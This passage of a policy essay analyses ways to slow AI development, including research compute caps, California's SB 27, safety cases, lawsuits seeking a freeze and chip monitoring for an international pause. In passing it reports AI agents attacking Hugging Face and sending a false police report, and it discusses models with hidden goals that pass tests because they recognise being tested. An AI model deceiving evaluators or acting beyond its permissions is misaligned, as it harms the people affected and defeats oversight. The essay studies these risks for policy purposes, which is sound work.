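1. The company logs the jobs that run on its chips, including how many chips each uses and for how long.
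2. It sorts the jobs into categories such as capability research, safety research and serving customers.
3. Outside auditors check that the jobs match their categories and that the company has no chips it has left out.
4. The company publishes the totals. Lifland considers this step useful but not essential.

Suppose a company has a million identical chips. In a 30-day month they provide 720 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). A 15% cap on research compute might change their use as follows.

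| Use | Before the cap | Under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 360 million (50%) | 108 million (15%) |
| Serving customers | 288 million (40%) | 504 million (70%) |
| Safety research | 36 million (5%) | 72 million (10%) |
| Monitoring, maintenance and idle time | 36 million (5%) | 36 million (5%) |

The cap frees 252 million chip-hours. The company in this example doubles its safety research, but the cap alone would let it give all the freed compute to customers. A legislature that wanted more safety research would also have to set a minimum for it.

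The AI Futures Project estimates that robust auditing would have an error of about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% might really be using 21%, or 151 million chip-hours. That would be a serious overrun, and a prosecutor would have trouble proving a small breach. But the company would still be using less than half of what it used before the cap, so imperfect auditing would preserve most of the cut.

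A cap set as a percentage of compute also allows more research compute as the company buys more chips. If its number of chips doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, 15% of the total would exceed the original 360 million chip-hours after about ten months. The company would still have less research compute than without the cap, but to hold the amount steady, a legislature would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the amount directly.

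Companies could try to get around the rules by mislabelling jobs or using chips that the auditors don't know about. The same tricks would work against a waiting period. To enforce one, an auditor has to know that no internal job is using the new model and that no customer is using it to do the developer's research. Lifland therefore argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs verified disclosure, although he rates his confidence in the whole analysis as only "medium".

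### Amodei's five principles

In his November 30 essay, Amodei outlined federal legislation that combines conduct rules with limits on pace. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
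2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government can block a release, or stop internal training or use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
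5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to stop training would be the biggest change, because none of the four current AI laws expressly grants it. Amodei rejects a general pause, but this principle would let a government pause training at one company or, if the evidence was bad enough, at all of them. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This protection is sensible, but a training run may last only weeks or months, so either the process would have to be quick or the company would have to wait for approval before starting.

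For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to improve later ones. That is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying, but at most a third of the nine months in the AI Futures Project's example. The rule would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would have to decide how large an improvement is significant. If each new version were compared only with the previous one, a company could avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements. The fifth principle is even broader and would need a measurable limit, such as a cap on research compute, to be enforceable.

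Amodei wants these rules in law because one company that ignored them could endanger the public even if all the others complied. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. However, some congressional offices asked for a draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff wrote one, and that Amodei said they had gone beyond their assignment and that he hadn't read it. Anthropic can offer technical help, but because it has so much at stake, Congress would need independent advice on the thresholds and exemptions, which could decide who gains from the law.

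### California's SB 27

The most detailed bill so far to limit the speed of AI development is California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. The legislature has not yet considered the bill. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027.

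Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the fullest analysis of the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. They endorse the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it. They describe its main provisions as follows.

| Provision | What the bill would do | Number still blank |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None |
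| Research compute cap, from April 1, 2027 | Limit the share of compute used for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents | The maximum share |
| Waiting period, from April 1, 2027 | Ban the use of a new frontier model to automate frontier research or materially improve frontier models' design or training | The number of days or months |
| Further state powers, from July 2027 | Let the Office of Emergency Services limit progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety | The state would choose the limits later |
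| Public reports | Disclose models' capabilities, the division of compute, and staff surveys that cover how much AI speeds up their work; independent checks start on October 1, 2028 | None |
| Penalties | Allow court orders and fines, for each violation and each day, of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is greater | The percentage |

The bill counts research spending, so unlike most of SB 53, it would cover a rich laboratory with no customers. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the emergency services office would adjust the caps on computing power every quarter. The office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome measures before using its further powers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator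 introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

The waiting period starts when the developer last changes a model's weights. During the wait, the developer may still test the model, serve it to customers, and run it for safety and security. It may also train the model further, but that restarts the wait. A company that improves a model every week would therefore have to keep an unchanged copy and wait until that copy was old enough to use for research.

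The bill's effect depends largely on the numbers left blank. A cap of 60% would not affect the company in the earlier example, which used 50% of its compute for capability research. A cap of 15% would cut that research by 70%. The possible fines also vary widely. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million a day would total $365 million over a year, less than 2% of revenue, which the company might accept as a cost of staying ahead. If the legislature filled in 1% of revenue, the maximum fine would be $200 million a day, and a hundred days of violations could cost the company a full year's revenue.

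Lifland and colleagues mainly criticize the exemption for small models. The cap and the waiting period apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below this threshold can already be better than a larger model that is several months old, so companies could do their AI research with the small one. This concern is well founded, since DeepSeek-V3 was close to the frontier at its release in December 2024 and was trained with only about a third of the threshold compute. The group recommends removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would bring many more models under the rule, but the $1 billion spending test would still exempt small companies.

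They also worry that the bill will do too little, too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a median forecast of May 2027 for AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and his co-authors' medians fall later in 2027. If he is right, the first limits would start about a month before that milestone, and independent checks of the companies' reports would start 17 months after it. The forecasters already favour slowing down, and such AI may take longer to arrive. But the gap between the cap and the checks is a weakness whenever such AI arrives, because for 18 months companies would report their own compliance and the regulator would have no power to audit them. The attorney general could investigate, as Bonta did with OpenAI, but he accuses OpenAI of obstructing that investigation.

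The bill has smaller problems too. It measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them, so a developer could pick the method that gives the smallest research share. Companies with a wider mix of chips would have more room to do this. Outside firms could do research with a frontier model without waiting, and the results might reach its developer. Lifland and colleagues also think the fines may be too weak, and note that only the attorney general could seek them and that the bill has no criminal penalties.

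Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier, because he would have worried that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. This is a reasonable way to weigh a risky law, but his case for SB 27 depends heavily on a forecast. If progress is slower, the state will have taken on broad powers over research before it needed them.

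Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on the same day. It would place state-assigned evaluators in large developers and let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Apart from this emergency power, AB 1 would regulate developers' conduct, while SB 27 would slow development even when nothing had gone wrong. The two bills could work well together, because evaluators inside a company might notice a false compute report long before October 2028.

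California lawmakers also proposed a freeze. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. Mowshowitz identifies SB 11 as a bill for an outright moratorium. Legislators can choose among conduct rules, a limit on the speed of development and a freeze in the same session.

### What counts as self-improvement?

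A law against recursive self-improvement needs a definition that a court can apply. Amodei defines it as improvement without human involvement, but a company could easily evade that definition by having one employee approve each step without really understanding it. A ban on all AI help would be too broad, since it would cover even a tool that finds spelling mistakes in a programmer's notes. Developers have used AI in their work for years, and human involvement falls gradually, so any line between assistance and self-improvement will be partly arbitrary.

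SB 27 limits compute and the age of models, which mostly avoids the need to decide whether AI is improving itself. But an auditor enforcing the 15% cap still has to decide what counts as frontier AI research. For example, work on answering customers' questions more efficiently might also make experiments more efficient. Lifland and colleagues call the bill's definition of the waiting period good but somewhat vague, and think it may need more detail before anyone can enforce it.

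Other laws manage with categories like this. The United States gives companies a tax credit for research, so the tax authority and the courts regularly decide which work qualifies. Particular cases are still disputed, but the credit works. A compute cap would reverse the incentive, because companies would want to classify as little work as research as they could. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. The tax authority can recover money years later, but a regulator can't undo a more capable model's contribution to research.

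Leicht objected in November that "pacing" means different things to different backers. The employees who signed the July letter asked the government to help develop tools for slowing down later. Amodei wants a short waiting period and opposes a pause, while Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 will gain time for a longer slowdown. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. Someone could support IFP's plan without wanting any company to slow down in 2027.

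Lifland separates two ideas that are often both called "pacing". Unconditional pacing applies a fixed limit to everyone, such as a 10% cap on research compute for as long as AI is taking over AI research. Conditional pacing slows a company only if it fails to meet a requirement, such as passing a risk assessment or having a particular safeguard in place. People who agree that AI is moving too fast can still disagree about whether a company with excellent safeguards should have to slow down.

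A bill can resolve the ambiguity because it has to specify what companies must do. SB 27 is already much more precise than the public debate, but it may lose some support when legislators add the missing details. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI employees Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao welcomed the California bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped that Google would support them. Another OpenAI employee, who posts under the name Roon, thought AB 1 seemed good but worried about SB 27's percentage caps on compute. These are individuals' opinions, and their employers may take a different position once they know how much research they would have to give up.

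### Could such a law pass?

In Washington, the main obstacle is President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so many Republicans would have to vote against the president. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

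Some Republicans already support narrower rules. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a bill by a Democrat and a Republican that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) reports that in November Republican Celeste Maloy and two Democrats published a plan for broader legislation. A shutdown requirement is much easier to support than a limit on development speed because it costs a company little until something goes wrong.

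A president who wanted to limit the pace of AI development without Congress would have a weak legal basis for doing so. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's site pointed out that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or capability caps, and that nobody has used emergency or defence-production powers to limit the pace of a technology. Lifland and colleagues think the government could impose such limits almost immediately, but acknowledge that some of their proposals may need Congress's approval.

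The outlook in California is better. Bonta sponsors SB 27 and AB 1, and the speaker of the state Assembly co-authored AB 1. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, support new AI rules. But supporting new rules doesn't commit Becerra to SB 27, and Newsom also said he wanted AI safety rules when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

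SB 27's April start date is a problem because a new California statute normally takes effect on January 1 of the following year. To take effect sooner, the bill would need to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Its supporters may have to choose between weakening the bill to win those votes and letting it take effect in 2028.

Congress could also override the state. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would block state rules on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it, but if it passed as written, it could stop California from enforcing much of SB 27. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a lawsuit from the task force could delay one.

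Companies could also sue, arguing that California was regulating work done in other states, where many of their data centers are. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were elsewhere. That ruling helps the state but probably doesn't settle the question, because the pork law applied to sales in California, whereas a research compute cap would limit what a company does with its own chips in Texas.

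Another objection is that new rules would protect the leading companies from competition. As Mowshowitz argues, this objection applies poorly to SB 27 because the bill limits only the largest developers and leaves smaller rivals free to catch up. Microsoft, which would probably have to comply, has called for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, according to Newsweek. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that governments will need to define the safe frontier in law in 2027. Neither Microsoft nor Suleyman endorsed a particular cap in these statements.

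Public opinion favours slower development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither result measures support for a specific law or how much people would give up for it. A cap on research compute might do voters little harm at first, because companies could use the freed chips to serve customers. Investors would notice sooner, because much of what they are paying for is the expectation of better models.

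## Is a ban easier to enforce than a set of safety rules?

To enforce a ban on large training runs, an inspector has to show that a company carried one out, while enforcing a rule that models must be safe requires showing that a particular model is unsafe, which may be beyond anyone's ability. Some people who want AI stopped therefore argue that stopping it would be easier than regulating it. Others think a ban would be delayed in court or depend on companies reporting themselves. These problems arise even within a single country with working courts and police.

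### Bright lines and judgments

Lawyers call a rule a bright line if anyone who knows the facts can tell whether somebody broke it. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a bright line, and a cap on the FLOP in a training run is similar. A duty to drive with reasonable care is not, because a judge has to decide what was reasonable. A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, like the one New York's governor had removed from the RAISE Act, would require a similar judgment.

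A ban on training is arguably simpler to enforce than a testing law because the regulator only has to establish whether the training happened. A testing law also contains a ban, since a developer presumably must not use a model that fails, but the regulator has to decide when that ban applies. This is hard because no existing set of tests can show that a capable model will stay under control, and a developer can train a model to do well on whichever tests the regulator picks. The company can also dispute each decision about what counts as a pass.

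A ban is easiest to enforce when it covers nearly everything. If companies may keep using existing models, a regulator has to separate permitted work from forbidden work. Existing models can speed up AI research, and better software tools can make them more capable without any change to their weights. Some advocates of stopping AI would therefore dismantle the supply of AI chips. That may be easier to enforce, but it would also give up many of AI's benefits, which may be too great a loss.

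Like a ban, many conduct rules draw a clear line, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Enforcement is harder when the law requires somebody to decide whether a model is safe enough.

### Can anyone show that a dangerous model is safe?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough to build or use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s. The requirement followed a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The engineers who write these safety cases know how gas leaks start and how steel behaves in a fire.

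*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a similar system for AI. A company would have to halt development unless it could convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment without clear principles while the company faced strong pressure to continue. Dangerous models would probably go ahead with the auditors' approval.

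A small calculation shows how good the evidence would have to be. Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, which is odds of 1 to 4. Every safe model passes their test, but a dangerous model passes half the time because it can often tell that it is being tested. After a pass, the odds are

1/4 × 0.5 = 1/8

or a probability of about 11%. To bring the probability down to 1%, the auditors would need a test that dangerous models pass only about 4% of the time. Repeating a weak test helps little, since a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again. Nobody can easily measure the pass rate either. Researchers can build models with hidden goals on purpose, but they can't be sure that a model that developed such goals by accident would behave the same way.

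Westover also objects that auditors who look only at the danger of using a model may ignore the danger that thieves will steal the methods behind it, and that companies may avoid risky tests and public releases to stay out of trouble. Outsiders would then know less about what the models can do. As a stopgap, Westover prefers fixed limits, such as keeping models less than six months old out of AI research, or cutting research compute to zero or to 10% of its level at the end of 2026.

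This argument is convincing against relying on approvals alone, but less so against using them alongside a fixed limit. In the example, even the weak test stops half of the dangerous models, which is useful as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. Westover also accepts that deciding how fast to go requires risk assessment.

### The Brookings objections

Most of the practical objections to a ban appeared soon after the open letter of March 2023. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that the government lacked the staff and technical means to check compliance. It would have to ask companies and universities to certify that they weren't doing prohibited work, and it had no easy way to list who should sign. Without a whistleblower, violations would be nearly impossible to detect, because data and computing power are easy to get and have many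 legal uses. Later that year, in the discussion of the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, one participant agreed that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it.

The missing list is no longer much of a problem for very large runs. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, which is too much for nearly every university. A much lower threshold would bring the problem back, because a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would cost about $5 million at the same price, and thousands of organisations could afford that. Conduct rules need a list too. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces in carrying out SB 53.

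Self-reporting is still a weakness, but it works better for a ban than for accident reports. OpenAI failed to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days according to the California Attorney General's Office, but no company could train a frontier model for weeks without knowing it. A false certificate would therefore almost certainly be a lie, and many employees would know about it. Knowingly lying to the federal government about such a matter is a crime.

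Brookings also predicted an immediate court challenge. No federal or state body had clear authority to order a moratorium, and a company could argue that the First Amendment's protection of speech gives it a right to train on lawfully obtained data. A new statute would mostly fix the lack of authority but would not resolve the First Amendment claim. Judges might decide that running chips is conduct rather than speech, but no court has settled the question.

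Conduct rules face the same kind of legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they moderate certain kinds of content. The court thought the law probably violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. A developer could try a similar argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk, so legal uncertainty isn't a good reason to prefer either approach.

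### What evaluators inside a company can see

In 2023 no outsider worked inside a frontier developer with anything like an employee's access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a team from METR had started to receive such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

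Such access matters for conduct rules. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests just before release come too late for dangers like the Hugging Face attack. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this work itself, but the dates support it.

Evaluators could also help to enforce a ban, and their job would be easier than under a set of safety rules. Someone with access to a company's job logs can usually tell whether tens of thousands of chips are working on one large training run. Judging risk is much harder. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

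Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed that evidence had been redacted, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. Readers would also have to trust a finding that no prohibited training run took place, but that finding would reveal fewer secrets, and a later investigator could check it against the logs.

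### One model under both kinds of rule

Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before any restriction began. It now uses another 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of tasks, so that it becomes much better at breaking into computers without help.

| Rule | Is the fine-tuning legal? | What the inspector must find out | Likely error |
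|---|---|---|---|
| No single run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Yes, since it uses 4% of the limit | How large the run was | Allows a dangerous model |
| No further training of a model whose total is above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | No | Whether the weights changed | Forbids harmless or protective changes |
| No use of a changed model until auditors accept a safety case | Yes, but the developer can't use the result without approval | How dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards work | Approves a dangerous model or blocks a safe one |

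A limit on single training runs is the easiest ban to write, but it doesn't stop a developer from training a model further in separate runs that each stay under the limit. Counting all of a model's training would prevent this, and SB 53 already includes fine-tuning in the total used to determine which models it covers. But this stricter ban would also stop the developer from training the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. An exception for safety training would solve that problem, but enforcement would again require judgment, because an inspector would have to decide whether the training made the model safer.

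Detecting the change isn't easy either. The fine-tuning takes about 2.8 million chip-hours on H100 chips, or less than 12 days on 10,000 chips. For a company with a million chips, that is 0.4% of a month's capacity. The AI Futures Project expects compute audits to have a 6% error, which is enough to hide about 15 such runs. The inspector would do better to record a digital fingerprint of the permitted weights and check that the models in use still match it, since any further training changes the fingerprint. This works only for models the inspector knows about.

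Auditors under the safety-case rule could consider the model's purpose. For example, they could approve a security company's use of it to find and repair weaknesses, with strict controls on access. But they could also misjudge the controls or miss an ability that the model concealed during testing. The developer might also argue that the change was too minor to need a new safety case. Someone who thinks one mistake could be catastrophic will probably prefer the stricter ban, while someone who expects most fine-tuning to be harmless will find it wasteful.

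### Capture, favouritism and bans that never end

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call capture. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional inquiry later criticised the arrangement's conflicts of interest. AI regulators will face similar pressure to delegate, because most of the relevant experts work for the companies or know people who do.

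Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic to act as an independent check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A law could guarantee access and pay for more staff, but it couldn't quickly create a large supply of experts without ties to AI companies. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one the California office that would set limits under SB 27.

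The industry may also design its own regulator. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, which is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and gets its money from them. That authority fines and expels brokers, so industry funding needn't make a regulator weak. But it answers to a federal agency, and the AI body would need similar supervision.

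Regulatory capture is harder to hide under a ban. If a friendly auditor approves a weak safety case, outsiders may have no way to show that the approval was wrong, but an official who ignores a prohibited training run leaves evidence of a clear violation. Companies would therefore try to influence the ban's threshold and exemptions before it became law. Private lawsuits offer some protection under either system. Mowshowitz endorses Amodei's view that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from liability for harm caused by carelessness. Under that rule, a careless company could still be held liable even if its regulator was lenient.

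A government can also use its power against a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026 because the company refused to allow its technology in autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August, but months had passed by then, and a developer blocked from training for that long could lose its place among the leaders. Officials who approve models have many chances to favour one company over another, and a ban that applies equally to everyone would give them fewer, unless it exempts favoured projects such as military research.

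One danger of a ban is that it may never end. *We're Not Ready*, an older post in favour of a moratorium on training above the level of the best existing models, would accept weak enforcement at first, hoping that it would improve, and would keep the moratorium until there is a convincing, scientific way to put limits on the risk. But if nobody can make a convincing safety case today, we can't predict when that condition will be met, so the same ignorance that makes approvals unreliable could keep a freeze in place indefinitely.

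California adopted a ban of this kind in 1976, when it prohibited new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. The United States still has no permanent disposal site for that waste, and no company has started building a nuclear plant in the state since.

A fixed end date avoids this, but the ban may end while the danger remains. The 1994 federal ban on many semi-automatic rifles expired after ten years because Congress didn't renew it. Brookings expected similar trouble with a six-month AI moratorium, since people would argue about an extension as the end date approached and companies would not know whom to hire or what to build. A longer freeze with a scheduled vote on renewal would at least make legislators responsible for the decision, but they would still need some evidence about safety to make it.

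### The lawsuit for a halt

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to impose a freeze under existing law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

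The nonprofits' suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta relies on the same ban on unfair business practices that California's attorney general is using against OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. If the suit succeeds, a court will have used a very general conduct rule to impose a freeze.

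Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the defendants, including warnings by their chief executives and a passage in Anthropic's share-offering documents saying that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint also describes agents that gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents may show that particular practices were careless, but it would be much harder to show that all further development is unlawful.

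The plaintiffs must first show that they have lost money or property, as California requires of private parties who sue under this law. They claim to have diverted resources from other planned work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That may be enough, because the state's highest court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023. A greater obstacle is that California judges can decline such cases if granting the request would mean doing the work of a legislature or a government agency, and setting the pace of an entire industry looks a lot like that kind of work.

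The order would also be harder to enforce than a limit on FLOP, because a new model might be better at mathematics but no better at hacking, and the judge would need experts to compare models whenever the parties disagreed. If the order held each company to its own best model, a company that was behind on November 12 would have to stay behind, while developers outside the case could overtake all five.

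Some states have asked courts to halt AI development unless the developer meets certain conditions. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), which also reported that eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge could fairly easily check whether OpenAI had accepted outside oversight,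 but to decide whether a self-improving model was aligned, the judge would need the kind of safety case that Westover says nobody can yet make.

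## Could a hidden training run be detected?

A court can stop only the companies within its jurisdiction. If countries agreed on a training freeze, each government would have to check on developers outside its jurisdiction, and would probably assume that other countries might cheat. It would need to know whether developers are following the rules at the data centers it knows about, and whether any others are hidden.

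### Two designs for an international freeze

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country. The rules for a training run would depend on its size:

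- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the run is illegal.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the coalition must approve and monitor it.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone may carry it out without permission.

The agreement would require owners to keep their AI chips in monitored facilities. Nobody could have a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside these facilities. At their usual training speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A small group could therefore run experiments, but a prohibited training run would be impractical. The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. It might last for decades.

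The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a shorter freeze in a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the group puts the chance of it happening at 3% to 15%.

Plan A's pause begins in 2029. Companies that have bought chips with the combined computing power of more than 10,000 H100s declare their purchases, chip factories declare their sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. New training stops, but companies keep running existing models for customers while devices in the data centers check that nobody is training. Within a year, the accounts cover every company with the computing power of more than about 2,800 H100s. Each side is then confident that the other is hiding no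 more than about 1% of AI compute. Training resumes in 2030 at a controlled pace, with almost all AI research visible to outsiders.

Both designs require governments to find nearly all the world's AI chips and keep them where inspectors can watch them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three parts: preventing misuse of the chips in monitored sites, bringing new chips into those sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

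### Watching the chips in known data centers

Inspectors could start with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no one removes any. These visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

A camera can't show what a chip is computing, so inspectors would also measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post on verification, argues that totals are too crude to show whether an operator is following detailed rules. Two examples are the FLOP used to train a model and the share of compute that goes to training instead of inference. Inspectors need evidence about individual jobs because some kinds of training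 resemble inference. Reinforcement learning, for instance, spends much of its compute generating answers, as a model does when it serves customers.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to collect such evidence. A tap on every wire that carries information between a data center and the outside world would compute and record a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data. An auditor could later pick some of the traffic and demand the original data. If that data didn't produce the recorded hash, the operator would have changed something. The auditor would need to examine only a sample, which helps protect trade secrets, but inspectors would first have to make sure the taps cover every wire.

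The monitoring technology isn't ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says it would take one or two years to prepare. It should be affordable, though. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the cost at several billion dollars for the initial hardware, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data center.

If inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, the owner can switch them off and the inspectors can check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough to prevent misuse at monitored sites, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building at once. But a complete shutdown would take existing AI services away from their users, and it works only while the host government cooperates. If the government expelled foreign inspectors and switched the chips back on, the inspectors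 could report this but not prevent it.

### Following new chips from the factory

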